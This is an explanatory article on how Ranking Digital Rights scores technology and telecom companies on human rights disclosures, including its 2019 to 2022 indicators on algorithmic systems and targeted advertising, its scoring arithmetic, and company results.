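# How Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on human rights and algorithms

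## From the UN Guiding Principles to a company score, 2013 to 2019

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a research group that scores large internet and telecommunications companies on how they treat their users' human rights, above all freedom of expression and privacy. Rebecca MacKinnon, an author and internet freedom activist, founded it in 2013. Its main product is the RDR Index, a ranking first published in November 2015 as the Corporate Accountability Index. Researchers check what each company has published about its policies and practices against a fixed list of questions and convert the answers into a percentage. A company gets credit only for what it has publicly disclosed.

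Many of the questions derive from an international standard that is older than RDR and applies to every kind of business.

### The UN Guiding Principles

In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), or UNGPs. Under them, states have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse, including abuse by businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing those rights and deal with any harm they are involved in. People whose rights a business has harmed should have access to a remedy.

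The UNGPs are not binding and create no new obligations in international law. Legal liability remains largely a matter for each country, and a government can make parts of the UNGPs compulsory. Ranking Digital Rights' *Governance*, a chapter of the 2019 index report, gives the example of France, where a 2017 "duty of vigilance" law requires multinationals such as the telecom company Orange to assess human rights risks. Under the UNGPs, the responsibility to respect human rights applies to companies of every size, over and above compliance with local law, and stays the same where that law is weak.

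Principle 15 lists what a company should have in place: a policy commitment, a process of human rights due diligence, and a way to remedy harm. The commitment (Principle 16) is a public statement that the most senior level of the company has approved and that its operating procedures reflect. Due diligence takes up Principles 17 to 21. Principle 17 defines the process, and the next four set out its steps:

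1. Identify and assess actual and potential harms, in consultation with the people who may suffer them. The company should repeat this before a product launch or other major decision, and periodically after that (Principle 18).
2. Act on the findings, which includes giving someone responsibility for the problem and a budget to address it (Principle 19).
3. Track whether the response worked, using indicators and feedback from affected people (Principle 20).
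4. Tell outsiders enough for them to judge whether the response was adequate, without endangering anyone or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality (Principle 21).

A human rights impact assessment is part of the first of these steps. A company can carry one out and still fail at due diligence if nobody acts on the result. Due diligence must cover risks to people, so an ordinary corporate risk register, which lists risks to the company, is not enough.

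Under Principle 22, companies should help remedy harm they have caused or contributed to. Under Principle 29, they should also run or join a grievance mechanism, a channel through which people can complain directly. Principle 31 sets criteria for these mechanisms, including that people know about them, trust them, and have some idea how long each stage will take.

In the commentary to Principle 15, the United Nations wrote that companies need to "know and show" that they respect human rights. Outside researchers have little access to what a company knows, so RDR set out to measure what it shows publicly.

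### From principles to indicators

MacKinnon had argued in her book *Consent of the Networked* that unchecked governments and unaccountable companies were together threatening democracy and human rights online. Ranking Digital Rights' *The RDR Standards Story* recounts that she proposed a ranking because there was little research on what the companies were doing. The work took about three years. According to RDR's *Methodology Development*, consultations began in the second half of 2012 and case studies followed in 2013 and early 2014. RDR then tested a draft on 12 companies with Sustainalytics, a firm that researches companies for investors.

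RDR took the rights it measures from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects privacy in Article 12 and freedom of expression in Article 19. It reasoned that internet and telecom companies affect these two rights most directly, and that people need both to exercise their other rights. On government demands for censorship or user data, RDR drew on the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an organization in which companies, human rights groups, investors and academics agree on principles for handling such demands. RDR based its expectations for how a company should run itself on the UNGPs.

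The influence of the UN Guiding Principles (UNGPs) is clearest in the governance category, where Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores companies on six standards, called indicators and labeled G1 to G6. In *2019 Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2018), RDR wrote that disclosure in this category "should at least follow, and ideally surpass" the UNGPs. RDR names a specific principle for only two indicators, Principle 16 for G1 and Principle 31 for G6. The other matches below come from comparing the two texts.

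| Indicator | What RDR looked for in 2019 | Closest principles |
|---|---|---|
| G1 Policy commitment | An explicit public commitment to freedom of expression and privacy | 16 |
| G2 Oversight | Board, executives and managers who oversee effects on both rights | 16, 19 |
| G3 Internal implementation | Staff training and a whistleblower program | 16 |
| G4 Impact assessment | Regular assessment of risks to both rights, with outside assurance | 17, 18, 19, 21 |
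| G5 Stakeholder engagement | Membership in a body such as the GNI, or meetings with affected people | 18 |
| G6 Remedy | A complaints channel, time frames, complaint numbers, evidence of remedy | 22, 29, 31 |

G4 fits the UNGPs well but not completely. It has no real counterpart to Principle 20, since nothing in it covers whether a company checked that its response to a problem had worked. Its scope is also narrower, since RDR considered two human rights in G4, whereas an assessment under the UNGPs should cover all internationally recognized ones.

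### How RDR calculates a score

In 2019 the index had 35 indicators in three categories: six on governance, 11 on freedom of expression (F1 to F11) and 18 on privacy (P1 to P18). Each indicator is divided into elements, single questions such as "Does the company conduct assessments on a regular schedule?" Researchers choose one of five answers for each element. Full disclosure earns 100 points and partial disclosure earns 50. "No disclosure found" and "no" both earn zero; researchers use "no" when the company has published something on the subject but specifically leaves out what the element requires. The fifth answer is for elements that do not apply to the company, which are left out of the calculation. If a company had full credit on three of the 11 elements in G4, a governance indicator, partial credit on two and nothing on the rest, a simple average would give it 400 points out of 1,100,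 or 36 percent.

For internet companies, researchers read the policies of the parent and of up to five services, so Google's 2019 score covered Search, Gmail, YouTube, Android and Google Drive. For telecom companies, they read the policies of the parent group and of its operating company in the home country, including mobile service and any fixed broadband. Ranking Digital Rights' *2019 RDR Index methodology* explains that the freedom of expression and privacy scores are averages across services, while the governance scores cover the parent and operating companies.

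RDR's 2019 documents don't make clear how the total is calculated. They mention only a "cumulative score" across the categories, which could mean an average of the three category scores or an average of all the indicators. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* defines the next edition's total as the average across all indicators, and the first edition's scores fit the same rule. In Ranking Digital Rights' *2015 Corporate Accountability Index* (2015), Google has 78 percent for commitment (the earlier name for governance), 68 for freedom of expression and 57 for privacy. The mean of those three figures is 68, but Google's published total is 65, which is the result of weighting each category by its number of indicators. The same weighting gives Microsoft's published total of 56, while its category scores average 60. The 2019 total was probably calculated in the same way.

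The rule matters because the categories differ in size. Two indicators apply only to telecom companies, which leaves 33 for an internet company, and 18 of those concern privacy. Governance makes up 18 percent of the total. G4, the only indicator on impact assessment, makes up 3 percent.

### The research process

For the 2019 index, RDR worked with 32 outside researchers in 17 countries, who read company policies in the language of each market. RDR describes seven steps in the scoring. One team collects the documents and proposes an answer for every element, and a second team checks those answers. RDR staff settle the differences, then compare all the companies on each indicator to make sure the same kind of disclosure earned the same credit. The companies see their preliminary results and can respond. Staff then compare the companies again, taking the responses into account, and calculate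 the final scores.

Two rules limited what a company could gain by responding. RDR considered only policies in force between January 13, 2018 and February 8, 2019, and it considered changing a score only if the company could point to a public document that supported the change. The second rule affected Orange in 2015, when its representatives told researchers that it tracked customer complaints. Because Orange published nothing about them, RDR could only note that disclosure might earn additional credit in a later edition.

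RDR also does not adjust scores for national law. If a government forbids a company to report surveillance requests, the company still loses the points, and RDR explains the circumstances in a written profile. National law can also raise a score. In 2015 Bharti Airtel of India received the highest score for remedy, largely because Indian law requires a complaints procedure. A score therefore reflects both the company and the laws of its home country, which matters when comparing companies from different countries.

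### Four editions, 2015 to 2019

The first index covered 16 companies and 31 indicators. Google came first with 65 percent, and Vodafone led the telecom companies with 54 percent. Only six companies reached 50 percent, and seven scored between 13 and 22 percent. "It's clear there are no winners," MacKinnon said in the launch announcement by Ranking Digital Rights (2015).

Companies varied widely on due diligence in the first results. Seven of the 16 had disclosed concrete measures to carry out their commitments, such as training, internal oversight or impact assessments. Even the better performers had gaps. Vodafone did relatively well on impact assessment but lacked assurance from an accredited outside body, and Orange was unclear about the scope and frequency of its assessments.

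RDR rebuilt the method for the second edition, which came out in March 2017 with 22 companies and 35 indicators. It renamed the commitment category "governance" because looking for a commitment alone was not enough. It added Apple and Samsung, since many people reach the internet only through a phone. It also gave every element the same scale of answers; in 2015 some indicators had used checklists and others yes-or-no questions. These changes make the 2015 scores hard to compare with later ones, as the data site WikiRate warns. The third edition, in April 2018, kept the same companies and method, which allowed the first clean comparison between editions. Google led in both 2017 and 2018, and governance scores rose more between those editions than scores in the other two categories.

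In May 2019 the index added Deutsche Telekom and Telenor, bringing the total to 24 companies, and Google lost first place to Microsoft. Ranking Digital Rights (2019) attributed Microsoft's position mainly to strong governance and consistent policies across its services. Google and Verizon Media tied for second, and Telefónica overtook Vodafone among the telecom companies. Few companies scored above 50 percent.

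Governance again improved more than the other categories, but companies had often published commitments without the processes to carry them out. Fifteen of the 24 had formally committed to both freedom of expression and privacy. Yet the average score on G4 was 25 percent, as RDR's Laura Reed reported in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights 2019 index finds tech companies 'still failing' to curb abuse*. Eight companies, all telecoms, gave no sign of assessing any human rights risks. Apple assessed privacy risks but disclosed nothing about risks to expression.

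The top governance scores all went to members of the GNI, but membership itself counts toward those scores. A company with full credit for belonging to such a body automatically receives full credit on G5, and GNI members undergo the kind of outside review that G4 rewards. The pattern did not hold for remedy, where membership brings no such advantage. Kakao of South Korea and América Móvil of Mexico, neither of them members, had more transparent appeals mechanisms than some members.

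### Algorithms and advertising enter the index

Until 2018, G4 had nine elements. They covered local laws, existing products, new activities, enforcement of terms of service, follow-up, review by senior executives, regularity and outside assurance. Ranking Digital Rights' *G4. Impact assessment*, which sets out that version, contains nothing on algorithms or advertising. After a public consultation in July 2018, RDR added one element on whether a company assesses the risks to freedom of expression and privacy from automated decision-making, for example through algorithms or artificial intelligence, and another on whether it assesses those risks from targeted advertising. Targeted advertising is shown to people selected by data collected or inferred about them.

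RDR asked a company to disclose only that it carried out assessments and roughly what they covered. It did not expect the company to publish the findings, since these can be sensitive, and it accepted assessments whatever the company called them.

Only three of the 24 companies earned any credit on automated decision-making. Ranking Digital Rights found that only Telefónica covered the subject in its regular human rights impact assessments. Deutsche Telekom's guidelines on artificial intelligence covered privacy but not freedom of expression. Microsoft disclosed that it assessed the human rights risks of developing AI, but did not make clear whether this included the algorithms in its own services, such as the Bing search engine. No company earned credit on targeted advertising.

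Google and Facebook, which both depend on advertising, scored nothing on either element. Only months earlier, in November 2018, Facebook had published the findings of an impact assessment of its role in the violence in Myanmar, which concluded that the company had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to incite violence. That assessment covered one country and took place after the harm had occurred. Facebook also received credit for assessing new products before launch, but it offered no evidence that it had examined its automated systems or its advertising business in the same way.

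These results come from two of several hundred detailed questions, and they had little effect on the ranking. Under the averaging rule, full credit on the algorithm element would have added about 0.3 percentage points to an internet company's total score. RDR had begun drafting separate indicators on both subjects by January 2019, before the results were published.

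## Writing standards for algorithms and targeted advertising, 2019 to 2020

The two questions on algorithms and targeted advertising in the 2019 index covered only whether a company assessed their risks. RDR had no standard for how a company should explain how it ranks a news feed, what it infers about its users, or whom it lets advertisers target. It wrote those standards between January 2019 and June 2020.

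### Why RDR revised the index

Ranking Digital Rights' *RDR Corporate Accountability Index* (2019), a document of draft standards from October of that year, based the case for the revision on how platforms earn money. A company that sells targeted advertising earns more when users see and respond to more ads, so it has a reason to collect a great deal of data about them and to design its services to hold their attention. It also has an incentive to favor controversial and inflammatory posts, because these hold attention well. Advertisers and political groups can use the same data to send tailored messages to narrow audiences. In RDR's view, hate speech, incitement and disinformation are side effects of the business model, and removing individual posts does not address the cause.

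RDR pointed to the online incitement to violence in Myanmar in 2017 and the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over the use of Facebook users' data to manipulate them. These cases show that the harm can happen, but RDR did not try to measure how much disinformation results from the advertising model. The argument about advertising also fits Facebook better than a phone company that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions.

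The revision also widened the set of rights RDR measures. RDR added freedom of information, the right to receive information, alongside freedom of expression. It thought a company could infringe this right by boosting falsehoods as well as by removing posts. It also added freedom from discrimination because automated systems can reproduce existing patterns of unequal treatment. In the October draft, RDR wrote that "Personalization is discrimination," citing a business dictionary's definition of discrimination as treating people differently, "especially in an unfair way." That definition would include showing bicycle ads to cyclists. RDR's summary of the final changes (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020) omits the sentence about personalization but keeps the dictionary definition. The definition's breadth matters less in practice because RDR asks companies to assess the risk of discrimination, not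 to stop personalizing.

### Human rights or AI ethics

By 2019 many companies had published principles for "ethical" or "responsible" artificial intelligence. RDR wanted them to commit to human rights instead. In *RDR Corporate Accountability Index*, the report on RDR's pilot study, Brouillette, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) argued that human rights standards apply more universally and give a better basis for holding companies to account. A company writes its own ethical principles and can change them later, which it cannot do with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

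RDR gave neither Google nor Microsoft credit for a human rights commitment, because neither had made human rights the standard that governs its work. Google had promised not to develop technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Microsoft wrote that it "takes into account" human rights when it develops AI. RDR's reading is strict but defensible, since a company can take something into account and then decide against it. A human rights commitment is still voluntary, but it lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with a text the company did not write.

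RDR found support in the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organization. On April 8, 2020, the Council's ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, which covers algorithmic systems. RDR had been working from a draft of it since 2019. The ministers welcomed ethical guidelines but held that these do not relieve states of their obligations to protect human rights. They recommended that governments ensure companies meet their responsibilities under the UNGPs when designing or using algorithmic systems. They also called for continuous evaluation of a system's effects, with attention to the severity, scale and likelihood of harm.

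The recommendation covers more than RDR's work does, extending to fair trials, freedom of assembly, economic and social rights, and systems that courts, police forces and employers use. RDR cites it as a basis for several indicators, including those on commitments and impact assessments. But the ministers addressed it to governments, so it gives RDR's standards some authority without obliging any company to meet them.

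### From risk scenarios to draft indicators

Ranking Digital Rights began by drawing up "risk scenarios" from news reports and published research, each describing how a company practice could damage human rights. It paired them with "best practices," disclosures that companies should make to reduce the risk. It published the documents on targeted advertising in February 2019 and those on algorithms in July. This approach kept the standards close to real events, but it could easily miss harms that nobody had yet reported.

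More than 90 experts from civil society, universities, industry and government policy had contributed by October 2019, when RDR published its draft indicators. Limited resources led it to restrict them to consumer-facing products and to the use of people's data in developing algorithms. A system that a company sells to a bank or a police force would therefore fall outside. Within those limits RDR concentrated on four risks:

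- ranking and recommendation systems;
- automated moderation and other restrictions on content;
- the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for;
- the vulnerability of algorithms to manipulation and bias.

RDR grouped related indicators into "families" so that it could add the new subjects without renumbering the index. The old indicator on impact assessment, G4, became G4a, G4b and so on, one for each subject.

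### The pilot

RDR then tested 25 draft indicators on five US platforms (Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter) and three European telecom companies (Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Vodafone). Some of the drafts were existing indicators with new elements. The research followed much the same steps as the index, but RDR did not test every indicator on every company, and it assigned no scores because the indicators were still drafts. It published the results on March 16, 2020.

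Again, only the three companies that had earned credit in 2019 for assessing algorithms disclosed any such assessment. Microsoft, the only US company among them, had begun its assessments in 2017. Telefónica, whose disclosure was the strongest, reported assessing risks to expression, privacy and non-discrimination, and looking further whenever an assessment raised concerns. Deutsche Telekom's assessments still covered only privacy. Again, no company disclosed any assessment of targeted advertising.

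A company's stated policy was a poor guide to whether it assessed its algorithms. Telefónica and Vodafone were the only companies with a clear commitment to human rights in their use of AI, but Vodafone disclosed no assessment of its algorithms. Microsoft disclosed assessments but lacked an adequate commitment.

Brouillette and colleagues concluded that the European telecom companies were ahead of the US platforms on commitments. But RDR had included the three telecoms because it had found in its 2019 research that European telecom companies were among the few to assess algorithms at all, so the pilot is weak evidence about telecom companies in general.

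Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) announced the pilot's results in *RDR pilot study underscores the need for rights-based standards in targeted advertising*. The best-known finding was that none of the eight companies disclosed how it develops and trains its algorithms. The pilot report supports a slightly narrower claim, that none had published a distinct policy on the subject. Twitter had described the technology behind its timeline in detail on its engineering blog, but RDR judged the post hard for an average user to find or understand.

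Companies disclosed more about ranking. Facebook explained in some detail what influenced its News Feed and how users could adjust it. Google listed variables that affected its Search results but offered no way to control them. For YouTube, it explained the controls but not the variables. RDR found nothing from Apple about ranking or recommendation on iOS.

RDR examined the ad targeting rules of Apple, Facebook, Google and Twitter. All four disclosed some limits. Twitter, for example, barred advertisers from targeting people by race, religion, politics, sex life or health. None of the four explicitly prohibited advertisers from targeting specific individuals, and no company in the pilot published figures on how it enforced its advertising rules. Five of the eight companies disclosed some information on what they inferred about users, but none offered users a copy of those inferences. Only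 Telefónica gave people options to control the use of their data in developing algorithms.

### What RDR changed after the pilot

Some draft indicators were hard to apply. No company had the kind of standalone policy that RDR was looking for in F1d, on the use of algorithms, or P1b, on their development, so researchers had to ask whether RDR had defined the policies properly. An indicator on which every company scores zero also cannot help rank them, but RDR kept both. This makes sense if the purpose is to tell companies what they ought to publish and to have a baseline for later years.

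Researchers struggled to decide what F13, the draft indicator on bots (automated accounts or programs), should cover, because the permitted uses of bots vary so much between platforms. Security experts also warned that if a company published its definition of a bot, people could use it to get around the rules. RDR cut the indicator from eight elements to four and dropped the request for a definition, along with questions about the total number of bots and about removing them from engagement figures. The remaining elements cover rules, labels, enforcement procedures and enforcement data.

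Draft indicator P19 covered users' access to information about the ads they see, including the audience categories a company has put them in and the advertisers trying to reach them. RDR reads only what is available without an account, and a person's own advertising categories would normally appear inside their account. Only Google disclosed anything relevant, and its disclosure was limited. Neither P19 nor draft indicator F14 is in the final list. F14 covered educational materials about misleading ads and the psychological influence of algorithms, and no company had met any part of it.

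In the same revision, RDR combined two draft indicators on advertising enforcement into one. It dropped a question on whether companies had guidelines for checking algorithmically generated audience categories for human rights harms, but kept one on whether a person reviews those categories. It also added an impact assessment indicator, G4e, on zero-rating, the practice of not counting data used by certain services against a customer's plan.

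Members of the Global Network Initiative no longer received automatic full credit on indicator G5, because the initiative deals mainly with government demands and at least half of RDR's new method concerned threats from other sources. RDR published a complete draft in April 2020, took another round of comments and finished the method in June.

### The final indicators

The final text by Ranking Digital Rights (2020) contains 58 indicators, up from 35. Some of the increase comes from splitting existing indicators, but 16 of the 58 deal entirely with algorithms, advertising, bots or inferred data. The main ones are these:

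| Indicator | What RDR looks for in a company's disclosure |
|---|---|
| G1, element 3 | An explicit commitment to human rights in developing and using algorithmic systems |
| G4c | Assessment of the human rights risks of targeted advertising |
| G4d | Assessment of the human rights risks of algorithmic systems |
| F1d | A policy on using algorithmic systems that is easy to find, understandable and in the main local languages |
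| P1b | A policy on developing algorithmic systems that meets the same conditions |
| F12 | Whether algorithms rank or recommend content, how they do so, what users can control, whether this is the default, and whether users can opt in |
| P3b | What the company infers about users, how it does so, and a limit to what the service needs |
| F3c | Whether third parties can target users, which criteria are off limits, a ban on targeting individuals, human review of algorithmically generated audience categories, and how the company detects violations |
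| F4c | The number of ads restricted under content and targeting rules, with a breakdown by rule, published at least yearly as structured data |

F1d and P1b each have three elements, all concerning whether people can find, read and understand the policy. The guidance for F1d describes a policy on the nature and functions of a company's systems, but no element separately tests whether the policy covers them adequately. A short, clear policy could in principle earn as much credit as a thorough one.

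Other indicators reward what companies do as well as what they disclose. Under F12, a platform can earn credit for disclosing that its ranking system is on by default, but it can earn the credit for letting users opt in only if it offers that choice. Ranking Digital Rights' *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems* says these systems are a concern because, when designed to maximize engagement, they can favor inflammatory content and, over time, alter the news that whole countries receive. Similarly, a company can earn full credit on F3c only if it bans targeting specific individuals.

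### How G4d works

G4d is the indicator on human rights impact assessments of algorithms. RDR looks for disclosure on eight elements:

1. The company assesses how its development and use of algorithmic systems could harm freedom of expression and information.
2. It assesses the risks to privacy.
3. It assesses the risks of discrimination.
4. It carries out further evaluation when an assessment identifies concerns.
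5. Senior executives or board members review the results and consider them in their decisions.
6. The company carries out assessments on a regular schedule.
7. An external third party assures the assessments.
8. A credible organization has accredited that third party to a reputable human rights standard.

As in 2019, a company does not have to publish the detailed results of its assessments. Ranking Digital Rights' web page for the indicator, *G4(d). Impact assessment*, defines an assessment as a review of effects on users' freedom of expression and privacy. The definition omits discrimination, although the indicator's third element is entirely about it.

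An invented example shows how the scoring works. Suppose a video platform discloses that it assesses the privacy risks of all its algorithmic systems, and RDR gives it full credit on element 2. The platform adds that its executives see the results, but not whether they consider them in decisions, so it gets partial credit on element 5. It discloses nothing on the other six. Its score is:

(100 + 50 + 6 × 0) ÷ 8 = 18.75 percent

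The effect on the total is much smaller. Two of the 58 indicators apply only to telecom companies. If the other 56 all apply to this platform, its total is the average of 56 scores, and G4d contributes 18.75 ÷ 56, or about 0.33 percentage points. A perfect score on G4d would contribute about 1.8 points, so improving on this indicator could raise the total by at most about 1.5 points.

This is still a large change from 2019, when the single element on algorithms could contribute about 0.3 points. The five G4 indicators now make up about 9 percent of such a platform's total, compared with 3 percent for the old G4. But a company could in theory score zero on G4d and still total 98 percent, so readers need the G4d score to tell whether a company assesses its algorithms.

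### G4d and the UN Guiding Principles

G4d covers the beginning of due diligence under the UNGPs fairly well. Elements 1 to 3 correspond to identifying risks under Principles 17 and 18, and element 6 to the expectation that a company will repeat its assessments. But G4d is limited to a few rights, and none of its elements concerns consulting the people a system may harm or assessing a new system before it is used. RDR addresses engagement with affected people in G5 and new products in G4a, but a company can earn credit under those indicators without having done either for its algorithms.

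The larger gap concerns Principle 19, which covers acting on the findings. In its opening statement for G4d, RDR expects companies to "mitigate any risks," but none of the eight elements tests whether they do. Companies earn credit under element 4 for further evaluation and under element 5 if executives consider the results, whatever they then decide. A company could discover that its recommendation system spreads incitement to violence, study the matter again, brief its board and leave the system unchanged without losing any points on G4d.

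Like the old G4, G4d has no element matching Principle 20, which covers tracking whether a company's response worked. Regular assessments might reveal that a problem has persisted, but RDR does not ask whether the company compares each assessment with the previous one or measures the effect of any changes it made.

G4d only partly fits Principle 21, on reporting to outsiders. Elements 7 and 8 cover outside assurance, which gives the public some reason to trust an assessment it cannot read, but the public still does not learn what the company found or changed. RDR could have asked companies to summarize the main risks and the measures taken without requiring the detailed results. Facebook had already shown that a company could disclose similar information when it published findings on Myanmar in 2018.

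It is easier to confirm from published documents that a company has an assessment process than that the process has reduced harm. That does not fully explain the gap, because RDR asks for evidence of action elsewhere in the same index. In F4c it looks for the number of ads a company has restricted, and in G6a it looks for evidence that a company has provided remedy to users who complained. RDR could have added similar elements to G4d on what a company changed after an assessment and whether the change worked.

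## What the first scores on algorithms showed, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021, Ranking Digital Rights (2021) published *The 2020 RDR Index*, the first index to use the new standards. The title refers to 2020 because researchers considered policies in force between February 2019 and September 2020. The index covered 14 digital platforms, including Amazon and Alibaba for the first time, and 12 telecom companies. Twitter scored highest among the platforms with 53 percent, and Amazon scored lowest with 20 percent. Telefónica led the telecom companies with 49 percent, and Ooredoo of Qatar had the lowest score of any company, 6 percent.

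### Why the scores fell

Google, which had tied for second place in 2019, came fourth among the platforms in 2020. Its score fell by more than 13 points to 48 percent, the largest drop of any company, and Facebook's fell by more than 11. The new indicators on algorithms and advertising lowered scores by about five points on average, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021).

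A company could lose points this way without changing any of its policies. Of the 56 indicators that can apply to a platform, 16 deal entirely with the new subjects. Suppose a platform averages 60 percent on the other 40 and 10 percent on these 16. Its total is:

(40 × 60 + 16 × 10) ÷ 56 = 45.7 percent

A company that averages 60 percent on the 40 older indicators and 10 percent on the 16 new ones would lose about 14 points when the new ones are added. A company that averages 20 percent on the 40 and 10 percent on the 16 would lose only about 3. This probably explains much of why scores fell most for former leaders such as Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Deutsche Telekom. Ranking Digital Rights explained that Twitter and Apple lost less than other US platforms because they disclosed more on some of the new indicators. Twitter's rise to first place was therefore partly a result of the new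 method.

To see whether companies had improved, RDR removed every new or revised indicator and element and compared the remaining scores with the 2019 results. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?*, 22 of the 24 companies in both editions made progress, and only Google and AT&T declined. Google had begun to require government identification for some developer accounts in its app store, which makes it harder to remain anonymous. AT&T had become less clear about how it handles user data. Most companies were therefore disclosing more about the older subjects, even where their total scores fell. The comparison cannot show whether companies had become more open about algorithms, because it leaves out the new standards.

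Such changes are a common problem in the field. In *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, Lokot and Wijermars (2023) examined seven rankings and warned that publishers draw attention to who has risen or fallen even though changes in method have made the scores less consistent. RDR put Google's fall in a newsletter headline but explained the cause in the same newsletter. Lokot and Wijermars also credited RDR with documenting its changes, though Lokot contributed research to the index from 2017 to 2021.

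### What companies disclosed about algorithms

*Moving fast and breaking us all*, an essay by Biddle and Zhang that RDR published with the index, reported that, as in the pilot, only Telefónica and Vodafone had published a commitment to human rights in developing and using algorithms. None of the 14 platforms had done so. Four platforms had published principles or an ethics commitment on AI, and six belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofit groups, but RDR did not accept either as a substitute for a human rights commitment.

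Only Alibaba, Apple and Baidu told users that their information is used to develop or train algorithms. Apple also promised to let users consent to and control this use, but RDR found no direct evidence of when or how they could do so. Total scores poorly predicted openness on this question, since Alibaba and Baidu tied for tenth place among the platforms.

Companies disclosed more about ranking and recommendation, the subject of F12. Nine of the 14 platforms gave some information about whether they used algorithms for this, though all were vague about how. Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and Yandex Search listed the main factors in their rankings, such as a page's relevance and quality. Facebook and Twitter described how they ordered their main feeds, but the information was scattered and hard to find. Google had no comparable policy for YouTube.

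Even a good list of ranking factors can omit experiments that change search results. In April 2020, Russians searching on Yandex for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny suddenly saw overwhelmingly negative results. Yandex attributed this to an experimental feature that it had since removed, but explained this only after public pressure.

Indicator G4d covers impact assessments. Biddle and Zhang named four platforms that had assessed whether their algorithms might discriminate or violate privacy: Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Verizon Media, which then owned Yahoo. Most of them said little about what they had examined or which people they had considered. The other ten platforms disclosed no such assessment.

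A company could do poorly on impact assessments and still score well on governance. Facebook had the third-highest governance score among the platforms, although Ranking Digital Rights' *Facebook, Inc* lists impact assessments among the company's weaknesses.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Biddle and Zhang wrote that Facebook was the only company in the index to have assessed the human rights impact of its ad targeting. That work concerned discrimination in the United States, so it does not contradict Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary*, which reported that no company disclosed anything about assessing the risks of targeted advertising to freedom of expression or privacy.

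The investigative news organization ProPublica had shown that Facebook let advertisers include or exclude people by "ethnic affinity." Civil society groups then sued Facebook for enabling violations of the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination against people looking to rent or buy a home. Facebook commissioned an outside civil rights audit, led by the consultant Laura Murphy. The audit's results, released on July 8, 2020, concluded overall that Facebook had failed to protect its users from discrimination and hate, according to *5 key things Facebook must improve, according to civil rights audit* (Abril, 2020).

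The auditors could say less about algorithms. They called Facebook's efforts to reduce discriminatory effects "nascent" and noted that they had not had full access to the details. Their recommendations included more concrete action on algorithmic bias. The recommendations were not binding, and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company would adopt more of them but not all, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent audit of Facebook finds that some decisions were significant setbacks*. As far as Biddle and Zhang could tell, Facebook adjusted its systems only to comply with US discrimination law.

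The public learned more from this audit than from a company's bare statement that it assesses its algorithms, because outsiders wrote it and anyone could read their criticisms. But the audit covered only one country and one kind of harm, while Facebook sells targeted advertising around the world.

### The 2022 Big Tech Scorecard

The next edition, in May 2022, covered the same 14 platforms, and RDR moved the telecom companies to a separate ranking. None of the platforms earned a passing grade from RDR. Twitter again came first, with 56 percent, and Amazon tied with Tencent for last place. *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard* (Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues, 2022) reported essentially no progress on algorithms in this edition, the first that allowed a comparison with earlier scores.

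Yahoo scored highest on algorithmic transparency, at 22.45 percent. Only Microsoft earned any credit on P1b, which covers whether companies publish policies on how they develop algorithms. The other 13 platforms scored zero. Microsoft's credit came from LinkedIn, which gave a vague explanation of how it uses people's data to develop machine learning models and how it addresses bias. RDR had only just added LinkedIn to the services it examines, so the credit does not show that Microsoft had become more open.

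Impact assessments also remained uncommon. Ndiwalana later reported in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that RDR had found fewer than half the companies assessing their algorithms in 2020, 2022 and 2025. Companies disclosed more about risks from governments. Microsoft earned a perfect score for disclosing how it assesses the effects of government policies on expression and privacy, but it disclosed much less about assessing its own operations. Apple, Tencent, Twitter and Yandex also published new information about government policies. One likely reason is that assessing a recommendation system may call into question how the company makes money, while assessing a censorship law examines a government's conduct.

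The verdict of no progress is slightly too harsh. To comply with a new Chinese law on personal information, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations on their major services. Few results in either edition reflect such a direct change in what users can do, and a government with a poor record on freedom of expression required it. Amazon also published new information about using people's data to train the algorithms behind Alexa, its virtual assistant.

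On targeted advertising, no platform earned more than half the available points, and Apple came last with 19.82 percent. Yet Apple had recently restricted other companies' tracking of its users, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, expected this to reduce its advertising revenue by $10 billion a year. RDR reasonably wanted Apple to disclose more about its own growing ad business. But the score is hard to defend as a measure of conduct, because it would mean that Apple had done less than any other platform to limit targeted advertising.

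### What a low score proves

Biddle and Zhang concluded from the 2020 results that the lack of public explanation "indicates that companies do not have oversight over how their own systems work." In the same passage, they conceded that companies might be following strong policies "behind closed doors." If that is possible, the lack of public explanation does not prove that companies lack oversight.

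A company that says nothing about impact assessments is somewhat more likely not to carry them out, because one that does can easily earn credit by describing the process. But companies also argue that disclosure would weaken their competitive position, and their lawyers may advise against putting more in writing than the law requires.

One of Biddle and Zhang's own examples counts against their conclusion. In 2016, researchers at Facebook studied extremist groups on the platform in Germany and found that 64 percent of joins resulted from Facebook's recommendations. The company had therefore measured a serious harm from its own algorithm, and its main failure was not fixing the problem. None of the elements in G4d tests whether a company reduces the harms it finds.

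Scores can also fall for reasons that have little to do with a company's conduct. In 2022 Microsoft lost credit for encryption in its email service, Outlook, because the document describing the practice had become too old for RDR to use. Researchers may also miss documents, which is one reason RDR shows companies their preliminary results. That year Google and the three Chinese platforms did not respond, so any such mistakes in their scores were less likely to be found.

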